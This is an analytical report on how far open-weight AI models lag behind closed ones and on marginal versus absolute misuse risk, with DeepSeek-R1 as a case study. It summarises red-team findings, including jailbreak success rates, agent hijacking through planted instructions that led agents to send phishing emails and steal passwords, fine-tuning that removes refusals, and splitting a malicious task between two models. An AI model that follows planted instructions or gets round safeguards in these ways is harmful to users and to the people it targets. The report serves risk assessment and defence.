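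One likely cause is contamination. If a benchmark's questions and answers are public, they can end up in the training data, and the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. A developer can also tune its model to familiar kinds of question without copying any of them. CAISI therefore includes tests that developers haven't seen, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, but they scored 44% and 60% on PortBench.

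The two tests also call for different skills, so this doesn't prove contamination. On MMLU-Pro, a public test of knowledge, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, the hacking exercises in Campos and colleagues' example, CAISI measured 40% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 73.5% for GPT-5. Cybench is also public, so secrecy can't explain the larger gap. Open-weight models seem to do relatively well at answering questions and less well at long tasks that require using tools and recovering from mistakes.

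The choice of tests matters all the more because evaluators have to combine them. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, treating models as pupils and tasks as questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task are therefore about three times V4-Pro's. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, V4-Pro should solve it about a quarter of the time.

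In the V4-Pro evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Someone who cared only about hacking would choose other weights. V4-Pro solved 96 or 97% of the problems on all three mathematics tests, slightly more than Opus 4.6. Nearly every good model gets almost everything right on these tests, so they can't reveal much of a gap. CAISI's trend lines also compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones, though the leading Chinese models it tested had open weights.

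The results for GLM-5.2 show how much these choices matter. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that it was level with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure.

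| Who made the comparison | What they measured | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
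| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The measured gap can also change when an index's owner revises its tests. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in the autumn of 2026, and the new tests set Chinese models back slightly. Tom's Hardware reports index scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and attributes the difference partly to the revision and partly to real progress by Western companies. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. A developer will therefore have to replace its tests from time to time, and should run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to see how much of a change in the lag comes from the new tests.

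Tom's Hardware also expects the lag to reach as much as nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to advanced chips and to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Raschka's figure of 93 days for December does not yet reflect such an increase, though the forecast may still turn out to be right.

### What attackers can add

Benchmark contamination makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, but several other problems make the gap look larger than it is, at least for an attacker.

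Evaluators may underestimate what a model can do. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks that it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the instructions that Z.ai recommends, scores were 5 to 10% lower. The differences between evaluators can be much larger. Concordia AI's best Cybench score for any model in its 2025 report was 40%, while CAISI got 73.5% from GPT-5, a model that Concordia AI also monitors. Differences in tools, time limits and the number of attempts could all contribute. If an evaluator runs closed models with good tools and open-weight models with poor ones, it will overestimate the lag.

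Price matters as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, an attacker could make more than forty with the open-weight one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, forty attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. A model that lacks a skill will probably fail the same way each time, so the real benefit is smaller, but tests that give each model the same number of attempts don't measure it at all. The price advantage also depends on which models are compared. CAISI found V4-Pro anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a low-priced closed model, depending on the benchmark. AISI's figures also use the developers' list prices, whereas somebody running a private copy would have to pay for the chips.

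The most important problem is that people can change an open-weight model after its release. Fine-tuning (further training) can make it better at a particular kind of work, so a test on release day measures only its minimum capability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, and warns that its safeguard results therefore show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. Even without modification, the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

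Before measuring the capabilities of closed models, CAISI turned off their outer safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers. This is the right way to find out what the models can do, but the public gets them with the filters on. An attacker blocked by the filters gets less help from the closed model than the published comparison implies, and may already find a slightly weaker open-weight model more useful. For that attacker, the practical lag could be zero even if the capability lag is six months.

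A lag therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of how well other models are protected. One new source is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it covers 17 benchmarks of model behaviour and finds that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate and that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

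### What a usable indicator would specify

The published lags look backwards. They tell a developer how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open-weight model. The developer needs to know when an open-weight model will be as good as its own newest one, which is the expected date of capability parity. A rough estimate is

months to parity ≈ 12 × (own model's score − best open-weight score) / points that open-weight models gain per year

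The rate has to be how fast open-weight scores are rising, because the developer's own score is now fixed. Suppose a developer's model scores 160, the best open-weight model scores 152, and open-weight scores have been rising by 12 points a year. Parity is then eight months away. If the rate could be anything from 10 to 16 points a year, parity is between six and about ten months away.

Even that range may be too narrow. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch's index and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Over the previous eleven months, starting from the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight score had risen by about 10.5 points a year. The formula would have put parity about seven and a half months away, in early December. But on Raschka's index, Kimi K3 seems to have caught up with GPT-5.5 in July, after three months. This is not a clean test of the formula because the two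 indexes differ, but a single strong release can bring the date forward by months. Kimi K3 was still some way behind on exploit development.

A developer could deal with most of these problems by recording how it arrived at the figure. The example entry below, for a model finished on 15 November 2026, is invented except for the range of 4 to 7 months, which comes from AISI.

| What to specify | Example for cyberattacks |
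|---|---|
| Risk area | Building working exploits and attacking company networks without human help |
| Test set | Unpublished tasks and a simulated network, with tools tuned to each model and a budget in dollars |
| Lag and its uncertainty | 5 months at the last open-weight release, range 4 to 7; 6 months today |
| Update frequency | Monthly, and within two weeks of any open-weight release that might take the lead |
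| Expected date of parity | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |

The entry should also state the rule for deciding that a model has caught up, because the choice of rule changed Epoch's answer by two months. For a risk in which one success is enough, the rule might be that an open-weight model completes the network attack at least once in ten runs. Kimi K3 has already done so. Two weeks is a realistic deadline for a first result, since UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release, before the weights were public. They could run only some of their tests, however, and their score for overall hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error. A developer would want to replace such a figure as soon as it had run the remaining tests.

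The entry needs a threshold to serve as a key risk indicator, and the threshold is probably best set on the expected date of parity. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. If the makers of widely used software need six months to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit, the developer should give them access at least six months before the earliest plausible date of parity. In the example, that date is mid-March 2027, so they would have needed access by mid-September 2026, two months before the model was finished.

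## DeepSeek-R1 as a test of how developers respond to parity

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is the best-known case of an open-weight model catching up with closed ones. It matched o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on several tests, but its safeguards were much weaker. Within three months, Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks that take rivals into account. This timing gives only limited support to the conclusion that R1 made developers relax.

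### How close R1 came to o1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and allowed people to train other models on its outputs. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1, and claimed that the two largest matched o1-mini, a cheaper version of o1. According to VentureBeat, DeepSeek's own service charged $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $2.19 per million of output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

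In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the model with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they had trouble using o1 from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 49.2% | 48.9% |
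| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was somewhat behind in science and far behind in recalling facts. R1 also solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, a contest held after R1 was trained, while o1 solved 80%, so memorised answers don't explain R1's result in mathematics.

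The software result is less certain. CAISI later measured R1 at 25.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, about half of DeepSeek's figure, although the two agree closely on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek had used a fixed procedure for the repairs, whereas CAISI made the model work as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools. Guo and colleagues admit that R1 could not use tools such as search engines. Hacking into a network depends heavily on tool use, and R1 was not very good at hacking in CAISI's tests, scoring only 16.7% on Cybench. CAISI gave no score for o1, so its results can't show whether R1 had reached parity in hacking.

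### What safety tests found

DeepSeek's own safety tests show how much the results depend on which version of R1 is tested. Guo and colleagues wrote 560 questions in Chinese, on subjects from drug-making to family ethics, and translated them into English. They then combined questions with jailbreaks (instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training) chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. They used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

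| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |

The filter compares each question with a list of keywords and sends suspicious exchanges to another DeepSeek model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. It runs on DeepSeek's service, so people who download the weights don't get it. A rival that tested R1 through DeepSeek's service could have concluded that it resisted jailbreaks better than o1, even though the downloadable model gave unsafe answers seven times as often as o1. Developers could not have relied on these figures in January 2025, because the safety report includes results collected that April.

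Anthropic ran its own test of R1, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the result to the podcast ChinaTalk on 5 February, sixteen days after the model's release. The test checks whether a model will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He didn't give a score or the number of questions. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China at the time, so his account needs independent support.

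He thought no current model, including R1, was literally dangerous in this way, but that models might become so later in 2025 or in 2026. In terms of the five factors in misuse risk, R1's own safeguards stopped almost nothing, but the uplift it gave was probably still small. The same lack of safeguards would be far more serious in a model that could really help to make a weapon.

Some independent support came in September 2025, when CAISI compared R1, its May update R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants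 instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

CAISI is a more neutral tester than Anthropic, but it still has an interest in the results. The American government had ordered it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The difference between 94% and 8% may also be due as much to training as to openness, since gpt-oss is itself an open-weight model. Like DeepSeek's own test, the jailbreak test measures whether a model will comply, not how useful its help would be.

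### What rival developers said and did

Amodei thought people were overreacting to R1's low cost. He said the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling roughly fourfold each year, and R1 was on that curve. The new development was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier. He regarded the open weights as mostly a "red herring", because security depends on how powerful a model is. A very powerful model would worry him whether China stole it or somebody released it.

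He wanted the United States to respond by widening its lead over China. If American developers were two years ahead, he argued, they could spend perhaps six months of that lead on making their models safe, but if the two countries were level, any pause would let China overtake. He therefore called for stricter export controls, including a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, which could still be sold to China. His argument supports more caution only while a developer has a lead. A developer that accepts it and then loses its lead has a reason to spend less time on safety.

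Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more direct about the pace of releases, writing on X on 27 January that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that the model would launch in about two weeks. An earlier launch alone would not prove that OpenAI had done less testing.

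In the spring of 2025, OpenAI also announced that it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. Özcan and colleagues recount that it promised to test the new model under its own safety framework and later delayed the release, citing safety. It released gpt-oss that August. R1 may well have pushed OpenAI towards open weights, but the delay suggests that the company had not simply lowered its standards.

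Meta, which had published its models' weights for years, treated foreign competition as a reason to keep doing so. *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which introduced Meta's safety framework in February, called open-source AI essential to America's technological lead and national security, but did not mention DeepSeek. When Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April, it published no assessment of the model against the new framework. The framework had not promised one, so the omission shows a lack of transparency rather than a change of policy.

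Anthropic's conduct in May is the clearest evidence against a general relaxation of safeguards. It judged that its new model, Opus 4, might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and released it under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. R1 had been available for four months by then. Özcan and colleagues point out that R1-0528, released within days of Opus 4, beat it on a measure that combined capability with minimal restrictions. CAISI's scores are more mixed, with R1-0528 slightly ahead on graduate-level science (81.3% to 78.8%) and far behind on software repair (44.6% to 66.7%). Anthropic could have used the science result as an excuse to weaken its safeguards, but did not.

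### Whether R1 changed safety policies

The safety frameworks in question contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer consider rivals' models or safeguards when setting its own safeguards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Developers at the Seoul summit promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit |
| October 2024 | Anthropic publishes its marginal-risk clause |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview of R1 |
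| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| Early February 2025 | Meta and Google DeepMind publish their texts |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes its text |

R1 cannot have caused Anthropic's clause, which is three months older. A general expectation that Chinese models would catch up might have contributed, since Amodei said Anthropic had known for over a year that DeepSeek was probably China's most capable developer. But then the cause would be a long-standing forecast rather than the shock of January 2025.

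Meta and Google DeepMind published their frameworks about two weeks after R1, just before the Paris summit. Meta said its framework fulfilled the promise it had made in Seoul. Large companies usually take months to agree on such documents, so both were probably close to final when R1 came out. The summit deadline explains the timing better than the content, because either company could have added a sentence about rivals in the last two weeks, or in December after seeing the preview.

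R1 is a more plausible influence on OpenAI's text, because three months is long enough to discuss and draft a new passage. The Seoul deadline can't explain the timing, since it had already passed. But by April three competitors had published similar passages, and several American companies had models about as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI would therefore have had much the same reason to write a marginal-risk clause without DeepSeek.

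Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Dated drafts.** If Meta's draft of October 2024 already contained the passage on rivals, R1 did not cause it. If the passage first appeared on 28 January, R1 probably did.
- **The models that developers cite.** A developer that uses its clause has to compare its model with something. If it cites R1 or another Chinese model, foreign open-weight competition matters in practice. If it cites a closed American model, domestic competition is the better explanation.
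- **Testing times.** Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tested its models for 90 days in early 2024, 60 days in late 2024 and 30 days in spring 2025. Testing was already getting shorter before R1. A steady 90 days followed by a sudden fall to 30 would be much more suspicious.
- **Risk ratings by area.** R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, with no good evidence of parity in biology. If a developer lowered its rating for biological weapons soon afterwards and cited R1, it was using general parity as an excuse.

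Developers publish very little about how they respond to open-weight parity. From what is public, R1 probably put some pressure on release dates and may have influenced OpenAI's framework. The claim that R1 loosened safety policies across the industry is not well supported, and it is false for Anthropic's clause.

### How a parity indicator would have read

A parity indicator could have warned developers of R1 two months early. In November 2024 DeepSeek offered a free preview that performed about as well as o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. DeepSeek also said it would release R1 openly but gave no date, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Reasoning Revealed*. A developer that recorded announced releases as well as actual ones would have known that an open-weight reasoning model was coming and roughly how good it would be.

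On 20 January, the measured lag would have depended on which model R1 was compared with. It was 34 days against the December version of o1, the comparison DeepSeek preferred, and 130 days on Raschka's index, which counts from the release of o1-preview in September 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had come closer to the frontier six months before R1. R1 attracted far more attention partly because it was cheap and came from China, though neither affects the lag.

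A careful developer that tracked each risk area separately would have recorded that DeepSeek-R1 had reached parity in mathematics, that its hacking ability was weak but poorly measured, and that its ability in biology was unknown. It would also have recorded that the downloadable model had almost no working safeguards. None of this justified a lower risk rating. The sensible response was to download the weights and test them for dangerous abilities, as Anthropic seems to have done within sixteen days.

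The hacking entry would soon have changed. CAISI's scores for R1 and three later open-weight models, all from 2025, show how quickly.

| Model | Release | Cybench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| R1-0528 | May | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss | August | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 40.0% | 56.2% |

The best open-weight score on Cybench tripled in under seven months, and an American model set the new record. The hacking ability anyone could download was rising fast, and the releases of 2026 continued the trend. The higher score does not mean that the gap with closed models was closing, because they were improving as well and GPT-5 still scored far higher.

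Safeguards in open-weight models may have improved too. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. These results are only modestly reassuring, because the tests differ from those of 2025 and anyone who runs the weights can still remove the refusals.

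A more capable model later drew less public attention than R1. Kimi K2 Thinking beat R1 on all eight benchmarks that CAISI reported, but a month after its release it had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as R1 had at the same stage. A developer that judged parity by the size of the public reaction would have noticed R1 in January but overlooked Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

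## Absolute and marginal risk once a rival model is available

The arrival of an equally capable, less protected model makes the world more dangerous, and it also lets other developers argue that their own models now matter less. Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities. Absolute risk is the probability of a given harm in the world as it is. Marginal risk is that probability minus the probability of the same harm in a baseline world:

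absolute risk = P(harm in the world as it is)

marginal risk = P(harm in the world as it is) − P(harm in the baseline world)

The difference is measured in percentage points, not as a ratio, because a ratio ignores the size of the baseline risk. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

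Developers have good reasons to work with marginal risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research centre GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this approach generally sensible and marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk. Nobody has enough evidence to put a firm number on the total chance of a rare catastrophe, but testers can measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Focusing on marginal risk also keeps a developer from spending money on a danger that its model doesn't affect. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it can only do what cheap and accessible tools already do. This standard becomes a problem once a rival's unprotected model is available, because that model also counts as a cheap and accessible tool.

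### How the baseline changes the answer

The rest of this section uses invented figures. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophic attack has a 1% chance of happening each year without any AI. Companies A and B have equally capable models. The chance rises to 5% if either model is available without safeguards, and it stays at 5% if both are, because attackers need only one. A has already released its model without safeguards, and B then does the same.

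| Baseline world | Chance of harm in the baseline | B's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4 points |
| The AI of 2023 | 1.5% | 3.5 points |
| The world when B released its previous model | 2% | 3 points |
| Today, with A's unprotected model | 5% | 0 points |

B's model and the state of the world are the same in all four rows, and only the baseline for comparison changes. A claim that a model's marginal risk is low therefore means very little until the developer names the baseline.

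Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first two baselines pre-AI and the last one post-AI. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies are inconsistent about which kind they use. Ziosi and colleagues add that some developers compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model. Most mature safety-critical industries, by contrast, judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline.

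A post-AI baseline rises with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could then grow exponentially. If each release is allowed to add a tenth to the existing risk, the total can double in about eight releases. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk when it becomes unacceptably high.

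A pre-AI baseline is also flawed, because in the example it attributes 4 percentage points of risk to B, although A's release alone had already raised the chance of harm to 5%. Deleting B's model would not make the world safer. A developer needs the last row of the table to see what its decision will change, and the first row to judge whether AI has made the world too dangerous. An entry in a risk register should include both.

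Comparison with existing products does not always weaken standards. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This sets a minimum standard for every newcomer. Using a careless rival as the baseline, however, weakens standards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

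### Estimating marginal risk in six steps

The best-known method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it to settle arguments about open-weight models, in which one side would point out that a model could describe dangerous pathogens and the other that the same facts were on the internet. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
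2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what the models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Capability tests leave out steps 3 and 5. A model that writes flawless phishing emails may add little danger if spam filters catch them as often as human-written ones. Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged six of the studies incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't by itself show an increase in risk.

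They also worked through two cases. The first was automated searching for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully. In February 2024 they concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open-weight models can now turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and Kimi K3 has completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, so the conclusion needs fresh evidence.

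The second case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make them, but open-weight image models let people without skill do it too, and there had been many victims. Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence of harm beyond what the older tools allowed. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, and nobody can recall them.

Their baseline in the second case was the world before such models. A company that released another image model of the same quality today could report a marginal risk close to zero by comparing it with those already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues allow this, since analysts may use other baselines, including hypothetical ones. Their method makes the choice of baseline visible but provides no way to determine which one is right.

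### Zero points each and four points together

If R stands for the yearly chance of harm with the listed models unprotected, the example gives:

- A's marginal risk given B = R(A and B) − R(B) = 5% − 5% = 0
- B's marginal risk given A = R(A and B) − R(A) = 5% − 5% = 0
- marginal risk of both together = R(A and B) − R(neither) = 5% − 1% = 4 points

Together, the two companies' models have made the attack five times as likely, yet each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk. A's model added 4 points on the day of its release, but once B's model is out, A can repeat the calculation and also get zero.

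The calculation also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If A never protects its model, B's safeguards do not reduce the overall risk. But if there is a chance q that A will later add safeguards or withdraw its model, B's safeguards reduce the expected risk by 4 × q points from then on. With q at 25%, the reduction is one point, as much as the entire risk without AI. For a closed rival q could be substantial, because its developer can change the filters overnight, but for an open-weight rival it is close to zero, because existing copies stay in circulation. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore strongest when the unprotected rival has open weights, and rather weak when it is a closed service whose lapse may be temporary.

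One way to resolve the paradox is to split responsibility equally. The two models together add 4 points, so each company is responsible for 2. The Shapley value from game theory gives the same result. It averages what each party adds over every possible order of arrival. The first model to arrive adds 4 points and the second adds 0, so each company's average is 2.

An equal split is fairer than assigning both companies zero, but it can't serve as a safety limit on its own. Suppose each company may add at most 1 point. Two companies with 2 points each would both fail, but five companies with equally capable unprotected models would be assigned 0.8 points each and all pass, even though the chance of an attack would still be 5%. Either the limit on each share has to shrink as the number of developers grows, or somebody has to limit the total.

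Courts have faced this problem in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. The usual test is whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can argue that he would have fallen ill without its mine, so none would be liable under the but-for test. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker.

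The parallel is closest when several models contribute to the same injury. It is looser for the central example, because the miner breathed dust at every mine, while the attacker used only A's model and B may not be a cause of the attack at all. Tort law also decides who pays after a harm rather than forecasting it. Still, "they would have done it anyway" doesn't always work in court for a company that defends a weaker safeguard by pointing to a rival. Williams and colleagues think the defence would be especially weak for a company that had recognised a risk, put safeguards in place and then removed them, because it could no longer call the harm unforeseeable.

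### When a second unprotected model adds nothing

The zero in the example depends on attackers being able to use either model equally well. According to Williams and colleagues, even when two models are equally capable, a company can match a rival's weaker safeguards without raising the risk of misuse only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the rival's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely.

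Small failures of the first two can make B's marginal risk substantial. Suppose that only 70% of potential attackers know of A's model and can run it, and that the added risk is proportional to the number who can. With A alone unprotected, the chance of harm is 1% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.8%. If B's well-known and convenient model loses its safeguards too, all potential attackers have access and the chance rises to 5%. B's marginal risk is then 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the 1% risk without AI. Switching is likely to be hardest for people who use a closed model through a website and would have to find hardware and set up an open-weight one.

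B could also be wrong about A's model. If there is a 20% chance that the model is much less capable than B believes and gives attackers no real help, then B's expected marginal risk is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points even if all three conditions hold. Developers' published scores for R1 and V4-Pro both differed enough from CAISI's that a 20% chance of error seems modest.

The third condition fails in experiments. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that is plainly malicious. An attacker can give the difficult part to a strong, well-protected model and the malicious part to a weak one that rarely refuses. One task, tested in 300 variants, was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused and scored 0%. Llama 2 70B,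 an open-weight model, was mostly not capable enough and scored about 3% at best. The two models together succeeded in 43% of cases.

Jones and colleagues had each model do both parts alone, which confirmed that splitting the task was not enough by itself. The gain varied a lot with the weak model. Mixtral, which managed 25% alone, reached only 31% with Claude 3 Opus. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Claude 3 Opus also wrote the tasks and GPT-4 graded the answers, but a grading error seems unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

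This experiment doesn't directly test the third condition, which concerns two unprotected models of equal ability, but it suggests that a rival's release can increase a developer's marginal risk. The argument for relaxing assumes the opposite. The strong model kept all its safeguards and never wrote anything malicious, yet access to it raised the attacker's success by about 40 points because an unprotected weak model was also available. Without the weak model, the strong one would have added nothing. Better refusals would not help much, because the strong model received only innocent requests.

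According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to combine models by studying an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe because their developers monitor use. In the five-factor formula, the rival's release would then lower s, the share of attempts that the closed developer's safeguards stop. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, since a new release by anyone could make it more dangerous.

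### Why accidents and loss of control add up

Somebody planning an attack looks for the least protected model, but a user who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot did not seek it out and would have been fine with a better-protected model. Suppose developers A and B each have 100 million users, and an unprotected model's health advice seriously injures one user in ten million each year. Ten people are injured each year if only A drops its safeguards, and twenty if B does too. B's marginal risk is the same whether or not A has already dropped its safeguards, because the ten extra people are B's own users.

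Loss of control over an AI system works in a similar way. If each of two unprotected models has an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, then

chance of at least one event = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

The second model adds 0.99 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the first, and ten such models bring the total to about 9.6%. The rival's carelessness reduces the risk that the second model adds only slightly, because there is a small chance that both fail, and then the second failure may make no difference.

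Real failures would probably not be independent, because developers use similar training methods. If half of each model's 1% risk comes from a flaw that both share and half from flaws of its own, the total is about 1.5%, and the second model adds about half a point. The second model adds nothing only in the extreme case where both models fail for the same reason or not at all. Williams and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that several escaped models could exchange code or reinforce each other's behaviour, which could push the total above 1.99%. Nobody has the data to say whether shared flaws or these interactions would have the larger effect.

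The choice of baseline is also simpler for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates misuse risks by first using historical frequencies and expert judgement to work out how often the harm would happen without language models, then adding the models' contribution. It has no such starting point for loss of control, which can't happen without AI, so the baseline is zero and AI contributes the whole risk. A rival's release of an unprotected model may give a company an argument about one kind of cyberattack, but that argument doesn't apply to the loss-of-control entry in its risk register.

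### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public attempt to measure both absolute and marginal risk before a release concerns gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what a model can do once somebody has trained the refusals away.

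OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss until it reached the High threshold in the company's safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. This question concerns the model's absolute level of capability. OpenAI also asked about the model's marginal contribution, meaning whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say that they gave the marginal question more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it.

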